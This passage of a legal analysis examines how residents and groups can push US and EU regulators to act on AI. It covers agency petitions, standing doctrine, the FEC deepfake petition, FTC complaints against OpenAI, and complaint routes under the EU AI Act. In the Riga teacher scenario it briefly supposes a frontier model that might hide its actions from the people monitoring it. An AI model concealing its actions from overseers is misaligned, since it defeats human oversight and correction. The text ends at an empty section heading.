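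That objection is strong if redress means preventing a particular loss. But redress seems better understood as making a loss smaller or less likely, because no one could ever identify which acre a vehicle standard saved. On that view, every reduction helps. Roberts was right, though, that the majority's approach has no obvious stopping point. A resident could use it to challenge the absence of almost any AI rule that might slightly improve her chances of avoiding harm.

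States can no longer rely much on "special solicitude", the special treatment courts have given them on standing. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states lacked standing to sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants. Three justices suggested in a separate opinion that lower courts should stop using the idea of special solicitude.

A state might still be a better petitioner on AI than the resident. It owns hospitals, water systems and computer networks, and may already be paying to defend them from AI-assisted attacks. If the federal government also overrode the state's AI laws, the state could repeat Stevens's argument that it had lost the power to protect itself.

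### What the ruling required

On the merits, the majority held that greenhouse gases plainly fit the Act's broad definition of an air pollutant, so EPA had authority to regulate them. EPA had also cited diplomacy and a preference for voluntary programmes as reasons for refusing. The majority rejected both because Congress had asked the agency to judge whether the gases were dangerous, and neither reason was relevant to that.

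The ruling left EPA with three lawful courses:

- It could find that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger the public, in which case it had to regulate them.
- It could find that they don't.
- It could reasonably explain why it could not or would not decide, for instance because the science was too uncertain for any judgment.

The Court set no emission limit and no deadline. It expressly left open whether EPA had to make a finding of danger, and said only that the agency's reasons "for action or inaction" must come from the Clean Air Act. The states had won the right to a decision on those grounds, but the decision could still go against them. In a separate dissent, Scalia (2007) accepted that EPA might need a reasonable basis for putting off its judgment, but found nothing in the Act that ruled out the policy reasons it had given.

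### The finding and its repeal

In December 2009, more than ten years after the petition and under a new president, EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding made regulation mandatory under the statute's word "shall," and the agency issued its first greenhouse gas standards for cars the next year. Industry groups challenged the finding and lost in 2012, as Earthjustice's *Defending EPA’s Endangerment Finding and Vehicle Emissions Standards* recounts.

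The endangerment finding was EPA's own decision, so a later administration could withdraw it. EPA withdrew it in February 2026 and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for road vehicles. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) calls this the largest deregulatory action in American history and estimates that it will save more than $1.3 trillion.

According to Harvard EELP, the university's environmental and energy law programme, EPA's main arguments were that it has no authority over pollutants without immediate and direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. Nashashibi reports in *EPA Rescinds Motor Vehicle GHG Endangerment Finding, Repeals Federal Emissions Standards* that EPA also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency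 to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had used this doctrine against an earlier climate rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

Much of EPA's 2026 reasoning repeats its 2003 refusal and Roberts's dissent. But in 2003 the agency avoided deciding whether greenhouse gases were dangerous, whereas in 2026 it presented its reasons as interpretations of the statute. That makes it harder to accuse EPA of avoiding the question, although its first reason is difficult to reconcile with the Court's ruling that greenhouse gases are air pollutants.

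Health and environmental groups and 18 young people challenged the repeal on the day EPA published it. Massachusetts followed in March with 24 other states and territories, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. The cases have moved slowly, partly because the challengers wanted EPA to reconsider first. They objected that the agency had replaced its analysis of whether regulation was futile after the public comment period closed. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, put off setting a timetable for the main arguments (Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, thinks the challengers are waiting for another president. In late July, most of them asked for a further 30-day pause. The court had not issued a final decision by early December (Johansson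 (2026), in *GHG Standards Repeal*).

Harvard EELP warns that if the courts accept that the Act gives EPA no authority, future administrations won't be able to regulate greenhouse gases under it either. The programme's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court, where none of the five justices in the 2007 majority still sits.

The petitioners of 1999 therefore gained much from their right to a decision, including about 16 years of federal vehicle standards, but they had no right to keep those standards. They have some protection against a careless reversal. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court set aside the repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the agency hadn't properly considered requiring airbags alone. But an agency that loses this way can try again with better reasons.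 If the resident won an AI testing rule, she would have to be ready to defend it against every later administration.

### When an agency doesn't answer

An agency can also leave a petition unanswered. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but the Supreme Court read this provision narrowly in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Conservationists wanted the government to keep off-road vehicles from damaging land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. The law required officials to manage the land without impairing its suitability for that protection.

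The Court unanimously refused to enforce that general duty. It held that a judge can order only a specific action that the law requires the agency to take. If Congress gives an agency six months to issue regulations on a subject, a court can make it issue them but can't dictate their content. A duty to preserve wilderness lets officials choose among fences, patrols, permits and other measures, so a judge who enforced it would end up managing the land. A statute that told an agency to "ensure that AI is safe" would probably be unenforceable in court for the same reason.

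Answering a petition is specific enough, but the Administrative Procedure Act sets no deadline for it. Courts judge whether a delay is unreasonable with six factors from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), a D.C. Circuit case that lawyers call *TRAC*:

1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. A timetable in the statute can show what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
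4. The court should consider what other work, perhaps more important, the agency would have to postpone.
5. It should also consider who suffers from the delay, and how badly.
6. The agency can be at fault even if it didn't delay on purpose.

The third and fifth factors would help the resident, but the fourth would help an agency with few AI experts. Courts often accept delays of several years.

Litigation over the pesticide chlorpyrifos shows what a petitioner can get from an order against delay. Two environmental groups asked EPA to ban it on food in 2007, citing evidence that it harms children's brains. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit ordered the agency to respond, and in 2017 EPA refused the petition. The groups sued again, and in 2021 the court this time ordered EPA to revoke or change its limits on chlorpyrifos in food. It could do so because the statute lets EPA keep such limits only if it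 finds them safe. EPA ended all use on food crops, but in 2023 another appeals court set that decision aside because the agency hadn't properly considered keeping some uses.

Such long disputes are still common. The D.C. Circuit is considering a complaint by two environmental groups that EPA has refused for 25 years to set standards for every type of incinerator, according to Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules*.

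### Should every petitioner be able to sue?

The resident may be "interested" enough to petition an agency but still lack standing to sue over its answer. In *Gettman v. DEA* (2002), a researcher and a magazine had petitioned the Drug Enforcement Administration to loosen its controls on marijuana. The D.C. Circuit held that the denial of their petition was not by itself an injury that gave them standing.

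Administrative law distinguishes between making rules for the public and deciding an individual matter, such as an application for a benefit. Courts treat a petition as the first step in making a rule, so they apply the strict standing test for challenges to rules. Savitz argues in *Adjudication Hiding in Plain Sight* (*George Mason Law Review*) that this is a mistake, because refusing a petition binds only the person who filed it and is therefore an individual decision. Savitz concludes that the petitioner should have almost automatic standing, as she would if an agency had turned down her application for a benefit.

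Savitz adds that this would give petitioners very little power. A successful petitioner would only make the agency start work on a rule. The agency would control the rule's contents, and anyone who later challenged the rule would have to meet the usual test. Without review, people may have no way to make an agency reconsider rules that new facts have made obsolete. This is a serious concern for AI, which changes quickly.

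The main objection is that, under *Lujan* and *Summers*, a procedural right supports standing only if it protects a concrete interest of the claimant's. An applicant for a disability pension wants money for herself, but a petitioner for a safety rule usually wants the government to restrict someone else for everybody's benefit. If a refusal were enough for standing, anyone could get it by filing a petition and having it refused. In *Massachusetts*, Stevens repeated that courts won't hear suits over the public's general interest in the proper administration of the law.

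Savitz's argument is strongest for a petitioner who got no answer, or an answer without reasons, because Congress promised both the answer and the reasons to her personally. Courts already let people sue when an agency withholds records they requested, without asking why they want them. The argument is less convincing when the petitioner has received a reasoned answer and thinks it is wrong.

### Which statute could require AI rules?

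The resident needs a statute like section 202 to repeat Massachusetts's 2007 win. That statute would have to cover AI models, name a danger for an agency to assess, and require the agency to regulate once it found that danger. No federal statute clearly does all this for frontier AI.

The closest general law is probably the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972, which lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission set standards to reduce unreasonable risks of injury or death. She could petition it for safety tests on chatbots that people use at home. But Congress wrote that the commission "may" set standards, and required it to weigh their benefits against their costs. The commission must also rely on a voluntary industry standard if that would reduce the risk enough and most companies would probably follow it. EPA lost in 2007 partly because it preferred voluntary programmes, which the Clean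 Air Act gave it no reason to consider, whereas the commission would have a legal duty to consider them.

The commission could also doubt that software on a distant server is an "article", as the Act requires, or that the Act covers danger to people who never use the product. Even if a court ruled against it on one of these points, the commission could reconsider and lawfully refuse again.

Other statutes impose stronger duties but cover too few uses of AI. The Transportation Department "shall" set safety standards for motor vehicles and must answer petitions for them within 120 days, which would help someone worried about self-driving cars. The Food and Drug Administration regulates software intended for medical use, which might include the hospital model but not a general-purpose one.

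The government's broadest existing powers over frontier models are even harder for the resident to use. The revoked 2023 order on safety test results relied on the Defense Production Act, which allows but does not require a president to demand information. The Commerce Department can restrict exports of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and it issued a rule doing so in January 2025 but abandoned it in May. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from both the general right to petition and the usual judicial review.

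An agency that granted the resident's petition under one of these older laws might lose in court. Developers would invoke the major questions doctrine and argue that Congress never clearly authorised a commission that regulates products such as cots and lawnmowers to decide which AI models may be released. In *Massachusetts*, the Court relied on broad language to apply an old statute to a new danger, but that kind of argument has become much riskier since *West Virginia*.

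Congress could give the resident a far better claim by requiring an agency to set testing standards for any frontier model the agency judges may endanger the public. She could then challenge the agency if it refused for diplomatic reasons or because it preferred voluntary tests, though not necessarily if it found that the models were safe. To stop a later administration from withdrawing the standards by reversing a finding of danger, Congress would have to declare the danger in the statute and require the tests directly.

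## Requests that US election and trade regulators act on AI

Without a statute like section 202, people who want federal action on AI must rely on older laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. Two groups tried this in 2023. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) for a rule on deepfakes in campaign advertisements. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research organisation, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate OpenAI and stop it from releasing new versions of GPT-4. Neither group got what it wanted. If they had gone to court, they would have faced quite different law, because Public Citizen wanted a rule and the Center mainly wanted enforcement.

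### The deepfake petition

Federal election law bans two kinds of impersonation. First, candidates and people working for them may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. In 2000, for example, a Republican campaign in California mailed a letter attacking its Democratic opponent on what looked like the local Democrats' letterhead. Second, nobody may raise money by pretending to act for a candidate or party.

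In May 2023 Public Citizen asked the FEC to make clear that the first ban covers deceptive deepfakes. The FEC has six members and needs four votes to act. On 22 June its members split 3–3 on whether to ask for public comments, according to Roll Call's *FEC deadlocks on whether to govern deepfake campaign ads*. Commissioner Allen Dickerson said the law didn't give the FEC power over such advertisements. The chairwoman, Dara Lindenbaum, had the same doubt but voted to ask for comments.

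Public Citizen filed a second petition on 13 July, arguing more fully that the FEC had the authority. It proposed applying the ban when candidates or their agents misrepresent opponents through deliberately false AI-generated content, unless the advertisement clearly says that AI made the content and the events aren't real. In August the commissioners voted unanimously to seek comments. They received more than 2,000, including a joint comment from 52 members of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024).

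Much of the disagreement was about what counts as impersonation. Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had shared AI-generated pictures of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist. According to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024), the Republican National Committee argued that this was legal because the campaign hadn't claimed to be Trump or to act for him. The best argument for the petition is that a candidate who fakes an opponent's words is speaking for that opponent. But even Public Citizen accepted that a rule couldn't cover outside groups, which run many political advertisements.

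On 19 September 2024 the FEC refused the petition by five votes to one. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) reported that Vice Chair Ellen Weintraub cast the only dissenting vote. In its official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), the FEC said that it can choose whether to open a rulemaking, that the statute is "technology neutral" and already covers fraud committed with AI, and that it will apply the statute case by case.

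The commissioners also approved an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads the law but doesn't bind anyone. The vote was again 5–1, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* by Torchinsky and Roberts (2024), whose law firm had filed a comment questioning the petition. Under the rule, the ban applies whether someone uses AI, a forged signature or an altered document.

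A campaign that used AI to fake a letter from the local Democrats would plainly break the law, and hardly anyone had disputed that. Public Citizen asked whether a candidate breaks the law by publishing, under her own name, a fake video of her opponent, and the interpretive rule doesn't settle that.

### Cooksey and Weintraub

The FEC's Republican chairman would have answered no. Sean Cooksey, in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition*, gave four reasons for refusing the petition and considered each of them sufficient:

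- The FEC had no authority, because the law bans misrepresenting who is behind a message and not false messages in general. A fake video of an opponent is more like defamation, which state courts handle.
- It had no technical expertise in AI.
- Campaigns had made little use of AI so far, so it was better to decide cases as they arose.
- A rule limiting what candidates say would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

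He also noted that several bills in Congress would give the FEC power over deceptive AI content, which he took as a sign that it didn't already have that power.

Weintraub, a Democrat, agreed that the FEC's powers were narrow, but in August she had told Axios (2024) that its authority was "not nonexistent". According to The Regulatory Review's summary of her statement on the refusal, she argued that the FEC could at least have explained how to recognise fraudulent misrepresentation, what difference a disclaimer makes, and whether a deepfake has to be deliberately deceptive. She thought a faster agency could have finished a rule before the November election.

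The other two Democrats, who had helped write the compromise, called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and hoped that Congress would do more (Lindenbaum and Broussard, 2024, *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*).

Cooksey has the stronger argument about what the statute covers, since a candidate who puts her own name on a fake video isn't hiding where it came from. But this doesn't answer Weintraub, because an agency with narrow powers can still tell campaigns where those powers end, and campaigns would rather know that before an election than during an investigation. Cooksey also praised the technology industry's voluntary safeguards, such as watermarks, but these are a weak legal reason for refusal on their own. In *Massachusetts*, the Court rejected EPA's refusal to regulate despite the agency's preference for voluntary programmes.

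Public Citizen called the outcome a failure of the FEC's mission in *FEC Inaction Betrays its Mission, Leaves Elections Vulnerable*, but doesn't appear to have challenged it in court. By May 2025, several departures had left the FEC with fewer than four members, so it could neither make rules nor open investigations. This made it hard to keep its promise to proceed case by case.

### The complaints about OpenAI

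The Center for AI and Digital Policy filed its complaint, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The center called the model "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety" and relied on section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

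Much of the Center's evidence came from OpenAI, which had published a document about GPT-4's risks. In it, the company acknowledged dangers such as disinformation, the spread of weapons and cyberattacks, and described its safeguards as limited and "brittle". The Center argued that no company in another industry could sell a product with so many known risks and rely on a disclaimer.

The complaint asked the FTC to halt further commercial deployment of OpenAI's GPT models, require an independent assessment before any future release, and set up a public system for reporting incidents. These requests are close to what the resident wants. It also asked, in a single line, for a rulemaking on minimum standards for generative AI products.

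In July 2023, Fortune and other news organisations reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC over whether it violated consumer protection*, 2023). The FTC had sent the company a long demand for documents, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz said covered OpenAI's advertising, what it had told people about its products' limits and risks, and its research into what consumers understood. The Center could fairly see the investigation as a partial success, although the timing doesn't prove that its complaint caused it. The FTC didn't halt GPT-4, and as of December 2026 it doesn't appear to have brought any public charge against OpenAI as a result of the investigation.

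The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another Washington research group, filed a second complaint on 29 October 2024. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) asked for testing before and after release, regular independent audits, and the deletion of models that OpenAI had built from unlawfully obtained data. The FTC had set a precedent for some of these measures in 2023, when it imposed monitoring and outside assessments on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition.

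EPIC was less worried about catastrophe than the resident is. It complained that OpenAI's safety work concentrated on "far-flung existential risks" when consumers already faced inaccurate and biased answers. This complaint suits a consumer protection agency better, because inaccurate answers and leaked personal data are injuries the FTC can document now.

Both complaints also cited official statements about AI, because the Act lets the FTC consider established public policies when it decides whether a practice is unfair. EPIC's complaint cited, among other statements, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked less than three months after EPIC filed. The complaint could still succeed without the order, since the Act treats such policies only as supporting evidence, but the revocation shows how quickly a request for enforcement can become outdated.

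The FTC's priorities changed too. In July 2025 the White House's *AI Action Plan* called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they didn't unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews. The agency was still interested in chatbots, and in September 2025 it had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to provide information about how chatbots that act as companions affect children. That order was for a study, not an enforcement case.

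State officials have gone further. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, accusing it of hiding serious risks from the public (Tom's Hardware, 2026). A group of states also subpoenaed OpenAI that month, according to Condon of the Associated Press. A person whose complaint the FTC does not act on may therefore have more success with her state's attorney general, though she usually cannot compel that office to act either.

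### Why judges leave enforcement to officials

Neither the Center nor EPIC appears to have asked a court to make the FTC act against OpenAI. Such a suit would almost certainly have failed, because the Supreme Court has rejected similar requests for half a century.

In *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), a Texas woman wanted the father of her child prosecuted for not paying child support. Local prosecutors refused because the state's courts had read the law to cover only married parents. She argued that this discriminated against children like hers. The Court held by five votes to four that she lacked standing, because a conviction would put the father in jail and it was only speculation that he would then pay. The Court added that a citizen has no legally recognised interest in whether the state prosecutes somebody else. Justice Byron White found the first reason strange, since legislatures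 threaten people with jail to make them obey.

*Heckler*, the case about lethal-injection drugs, extended this caution to agencies, although it concerned judicial review rather than standing. Justice William Rehnquist explained why judges shouldn't ordinarily second-guess an agency's refusal to enforce the law. An agency has to decide whether anyone broke the law, whether it is likely to win, and whether its staff would do more good elsewhere. When it declines to act, it doesn't use its power to coerce anybody, and its choice resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge a suspect, which American law has long left to the executive.

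A judge reviewing the FTC's decision on the GPT-4 complaint would have to weigh that complaint against the agency's other work. The FTC receives millions of reports a year about scams, debt collectors and identity theft. A court that sees only the OpenAI complaint can't tell which of these the agency would drop to pursue it.

Congress can overcome the *Heckler* presumption by telling an agency how to choose its cases. The Court left open whether judges could review a refusal to act if the agency refused only because it wrongly believed it had no authority, or if it had adopted a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. Neither possibility would help much in a suit against the FTC, because it investigated OpenAI and has brought other AI cases.

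In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court took the same approach even though federal law says that officials "shall" arrest certain immigrants. The Biden administration had told officials to concentrate on people who threatened national security, public safety or the border. Texas and Louisiana showed that they would have to spend money on people the government didn't arrest, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that the states lacked standing. He wrote that no administration had ever had enough money to arrest everyone the law covered, and that the Constitution gives decisions about arrests and prosecutions to the president.

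Kavanaugh acknowledged that a case might come out differently if Congress expressly authorised the suit, or if the government stopped enforcing a law altogether. Without such an exception, the resident would be in a worse position than Texas, which could at least show financial costs.

The main criticism of these cases is that they protect agencies' inaction much more than their action. If the FTC had ordered OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, the company could have gone to court, and the FTC would have had to defend its evidence and its reading of the law. The FTC issued no such order, so the people who considered themselves in danger had nothing to challenge. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who agreed with the result in *Heckler* but not the reasoning, wrote that Congress created agencies partly because a government's failure to act can ruin lives as surely as coercion does. The legal scholar Lisa Schultz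 Bressman argued in a 2004 article that an industry's private influence on its regulator is hardest to detect when the regulator doesn't explain its inaction.

Rehnquist's point about coercion is a reason to give companies a hearing, but it doesn't justify denying one to everyone else. The argument from scarce resources is better, but it supports leaving the final choice to the agency, not necessarily excusing the agency from explaining itself. Marshall would have let judges check whether a refusal had a lawful and rational basis, and he would have upheld the agency's decision in *Heckler* because it had given one. But an agency that had to write a defensible answer to every complaint would have fewer people left to pursue any of them.

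### Election law's exception

Anyone who believes that a campaign has broken federal election law can file a complaint with the Federal Election Commission (FEC). If the FEC dismisses the complaint, or does nothing for 120 days, a "party aggrieved" can sue in federal court in Washington. If the judge finds the dismissal or delay contrary to law, the judge can give the FEC 30 days to correct it. If the FEC doesn't, the person who complained can sue the alleged violator directly.

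People use this clause regularly. For example, the Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours stricter election rules, sued the FEC under it in September 2024. The commissioners voted 4–2 to defend the case (Allen, 2024, *Certification*).

*FEC v. Akins* (1998) addressed whether the Constitution permits such suits. A group of voters complained to the FEC that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a lobbying group, had spent enough on elections to count as a political committee, which would have required it to disclose its donors and spending. The FEC dismissed the complaint because it found that influencing elections wasn't AIPAC's main purpose.

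The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the voters had standing. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that they lacked information that would help them judge candidates and that, on their reading of the law, AIPAC had to publish. Because this injury was concrete, it didn't matter that every other voter shared it. He explained that a widely shared harm doesn't give standing when it is also abstract, such as harm to a general interest in seeing the law obeyed. *Heckler* didn't prevent review, because Congress had expressly provided for it.

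The FEC also argued that winning might not help the voters, because it could still use its discretion to dismiss their complaint again. Breyer answered that people harmed by a discretionary decision can object that it rests on a legal mistake, even if the agency may reach the same result for a better reason. The FEC later dismissed the complaint again on another ground, and a judge upheld that decision in 2010, more than twenty years after the voters complained.

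Justice Scalia dissented, largely for the reasons he had given in *Lujan*.

The clause is weaker than it looks. In 2018 a panel of the D.C. Circuit held that judges couldn't review a dismissal if the commissioners who blocked the case had relied on their enforcement discretion. Other judges on that court have objected that this lets three commissioners avoid review by adding a sentence about priorities, even though Congress wrote the clause to stop them from blocking cases.

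The Federal Trade Commission Act has no such clause. It directs the FTC to bring a case when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law and thinks a case would serve the public interest, so the FTC makes both judgements itself. In 2012, EPIC sued to make the FTC enforce a settlement with Google that had resulted partly from an earlier EPIC complaint. Google was about to combine its users' data across its services, which EPIC believed would breach the settlement. A federal judge dismissed the case within weeks because of *Heckler*, and an appeals court agreed.

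### A dismissed complaint and a refused rule

Public Citizen couldn't use the special clause in election law either, because the clause covers complaints about particular violations and Public Citizen had asked for a rule. It would have had to challenge the refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act, like the petitioners in *Massachusetts*.

| | Federal Election Commission | Federal Trade Commission |
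|---|---|---|
| Refuses to act on a complaint about a particular violation | An aggrieved party can sue under election law | Judges ordinarily won't review it |
| Refuses to make a rule | Judges can review its reasons but defer heavily | Judges can review its reasons but defer heavily |

A group that challenges the FEC's refusal to make a rule can win in court and still not get the rule. In 2014 a group called Level the Playing Field asked the FEC for a rule to stop the organisers of presidential debates from excluding candidates who polled below 15 per cent. The FEC refused, and in 2017 a judge held that it hadn't properly considered the evidence. The FEC refused again with a longer explanation, which the courts accepted.

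Public Citizen might not have got even that far, because courts generally let an agency choose between making a rule and deciding cases one by one, and the FEC had said which it preferred. Standing would also have been a problem. The voters in *Akins* relied on a statute that they said already entitled them to AIPAC's records, whereas no federal statute entitles voters to know whether AI made a campaign advertisement. Public Citizen wanted a rule that would encourage labels disclosing this, but it is much harder to claim an injury from lacking information that the law doesn't yet require anyone to disclose.

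A complaint about one particular deepfake could work better. Suppose a Senate candidate sends out a fake recording, disguised as a message from her opponent's campaign, in which he seems to tell his supporters to stay at home. The opponent has an obvious personal injury. If the FEC dismissed his complaint because it thought the law didn't cover AI recordings, he could sue and cite the FEC's own interpretive rule. A voter who merely heard the recording would find it harder to sue, since she would be complaining of deception rather than of missing records.

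The Center's request for minimum standards was also, in principle, easier to take to court than its request to halt GPT-4. But the FTC Act permits rules on unfair practices without requiring them, and only if the agency has reason to believe the practices are prevalent. The agency could therefore easily refuse a request made in a complaint about one company. The Center would have had a better claim to a reasoned answer if it had filed a separate petition with evidence that developers across the industry were releasing models without independent tests.

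## Complaint rights under the European Union's AI Act

Unlike the groups that complained about AI in Washington, Europeans can rely on a law about AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that develop the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that don't. But an ordinary resident who thinks a company has broken these particular rules has no formal right to complain.

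### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and AI systems, which are products built with a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale follow EU rules, enforce most of the rules on systems. The Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office.

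Articles 53 to 55 contain the main duties of model providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the market. These duties generally include keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Their providers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

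The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Under the amendment, the AI Office also supervises most systems whose provider developed the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office therefore usually supervises a developer's own chatbot.

### The routes and the gap

People can bring a possible breach to the authorities' attention in several ways:

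| Route | Who can use it | Subject | What the authority does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 85 complaint to a national authority | Anyone | AI systems | Must take it into account |
| Article 85 complaint to the AI Office | Anyone, under their own name | Systems that the AI Office supervises | May use its powers |
| Article 89(2) complaint | Companies that build systems on a general-purpose model | General-purpose models | Examines the complaint |
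| Article 90 alert | The scientific panel, by majority vote | General-purpose models | Must decide within two weeks whether to act |
| Whistleblower tool | People connected to a provider through their work | Models and systems | Receives anonymous reports and can ask follow-up questions |

Article 85 appears to give the broadest right to complain. According to the amended text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act may complain to "the relevant market surveillance authority". Yet the European Commission tells people not to use its general complaints tool for infringements of Articles 53 to 55. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers those articles, but only for companies that build on someone else's model.

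The Commission is probably right to exclude infringements involving general-purpose models from Article 85, although a resident could object that the article covers any infringement of the Act and that these are the most important. No market surveillance authority has power over general-purpose models, because the Act gives that power exclusively to the Commission. The Act also gives companies that build on a model their own right to complain about it, which they would hardly need if everyone already had one. *Recital 162*, in the Act's preamble, likewise mentions only these companies as complainants about models.

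### A teacher in Riga

Suppose a teacher in Riga reads the safety report for a new frontier model. The developer tested whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, but not whether it would hide its actions from the people monitoring it. She thinks the risk assessment breaches Article 55.

The teacher could begin with the Consumer Rights Protection Centre, Latvia's contact point for the Act. The Centre can't investigate the model, but it could ask the Commission to do so if that would help with the Centre's own work. If it suspected that the developer's chatbot broke the rules on AI systems, it could also send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office would then have four months to say whether it would act and, if not, why. That is close to what the teacher wants, but the AI Office owes the answer to the Latvian authorities, not to her.

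She could complain to the AI Office about the chatbot directly. But if she wrote that the model's risk assessment was inadequate, her complaint would fall under the exclusion. She would have to complain about something else, perhaps that the chatbot doesn't tell people they are talking to a machine. The Act requires risk management for "high-risk" systems, but those rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't in that category.

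Her position would change if she sold a homework app built on the model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89* sets no minimum size for a company that complains, and doesn't require the breach to have harmed its business. An app with fifty users might be enough, and a safety charity could release one for the purpose, although the Commission might call that a sham. An established company would be a more credible complainant but has more to lose. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the company has to give its name and that the developer it accuses can get access to the file, so few companies will want to complain about a supplier they depend on.

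The teacher could also write to members of the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level. At least half of the panel, plus one, would have to vote for the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). A missing test might not persuade them, because it doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. The teacher has no right to make the panel consider her letter, and even after an alert, the AI Office can decide to do nothing.

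People with no professional connection to an AI developer cannot use the whistleblower tool. An employee of the developer could, and would have far better evidence about any tests the company skipped. EU law protects people from retaliation when they report breaches they discover at work.

If all this fails, she can send the AI Office an ordinary letter. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles her to a reply in her own language. The AI Office can then open an investigation on its own initiative, but it is not required to.

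### What an authority owes a complainant

Even a complaint that clearly falls under Article 85 creates only modest duties. Suppose a teacher in Latvia complains that her school has bought software that reads pupils' emotions, most of which the Act bans in schools. The Latvian authority must take her complaint into account when it decides what to check, and must have a procedure for following up complaints. But Article 85 sets no deadline for an answer and has no clause letting her challenge the answer in court. When the AI Office receives a complaint about a system it supervises, the Act provides only that it "may" use its powers.

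In 2023 the European Parliament proposed letting people go to court to challenge a national authority's decision, or if the authority ignored their complaint for three months. The final law kept the right to complain but left out the right to sue.

Parliament had taken the idea from the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation. That law requires an authority to investigate a complaint as far as appropriate, and the complainant can go to court if she hears nothing for three months or disagrees with a binding decision.

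In the *SCHUFA* cases (2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that judges must fully review the substance of a data protection authority's decision on a complaint. Two Germans had come out of insolvency with orders cancelling their remaining debts. The public register kept such orders for six months, but SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, kept copies for three years, which could make it harder to get a loan or rent a flat. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse refused to act on their complaints. The Court rejected the authority's argument that a complaint was like a petition, so judges could check only that the authority had dealt with it and reported the result.

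In *Land Hessen* (2024), the Court held that full review doesn't give complainants control over the penalty. An employee of a savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she hadn't copied the data or passed it on. The customer wanted the data protection authority to fine the bank. The Court held that an authority that finds a breach doesn't have to impose a fine or use any other corrective power if doing so isn't appropriate, necessary or proportionate.

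The teacher can't rely directly on these rulings, because they rest on a clause that the AI Act lacks. The two laws also differ in who may complain. The data protection right belongs to the person whose data a company has misused, just as the pensioner's claim belongs to her. Article 85 lets anybody complain, including people whom the breach hasn't affected, so it is closer to reporting a pothole. Legislators could give everyone this right because it requires so little of the authority.

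A complainant might still have her case heard by a Latvian court if the authority discarded her complaint unread. Article 85 leaves other legal remedies open, and EU law requires national courts to protect the rights it creates. A judge could reasonably order the authority to consider the complaint, but would have little basis for telling it what to conclude.

### The AI Office since August 2026

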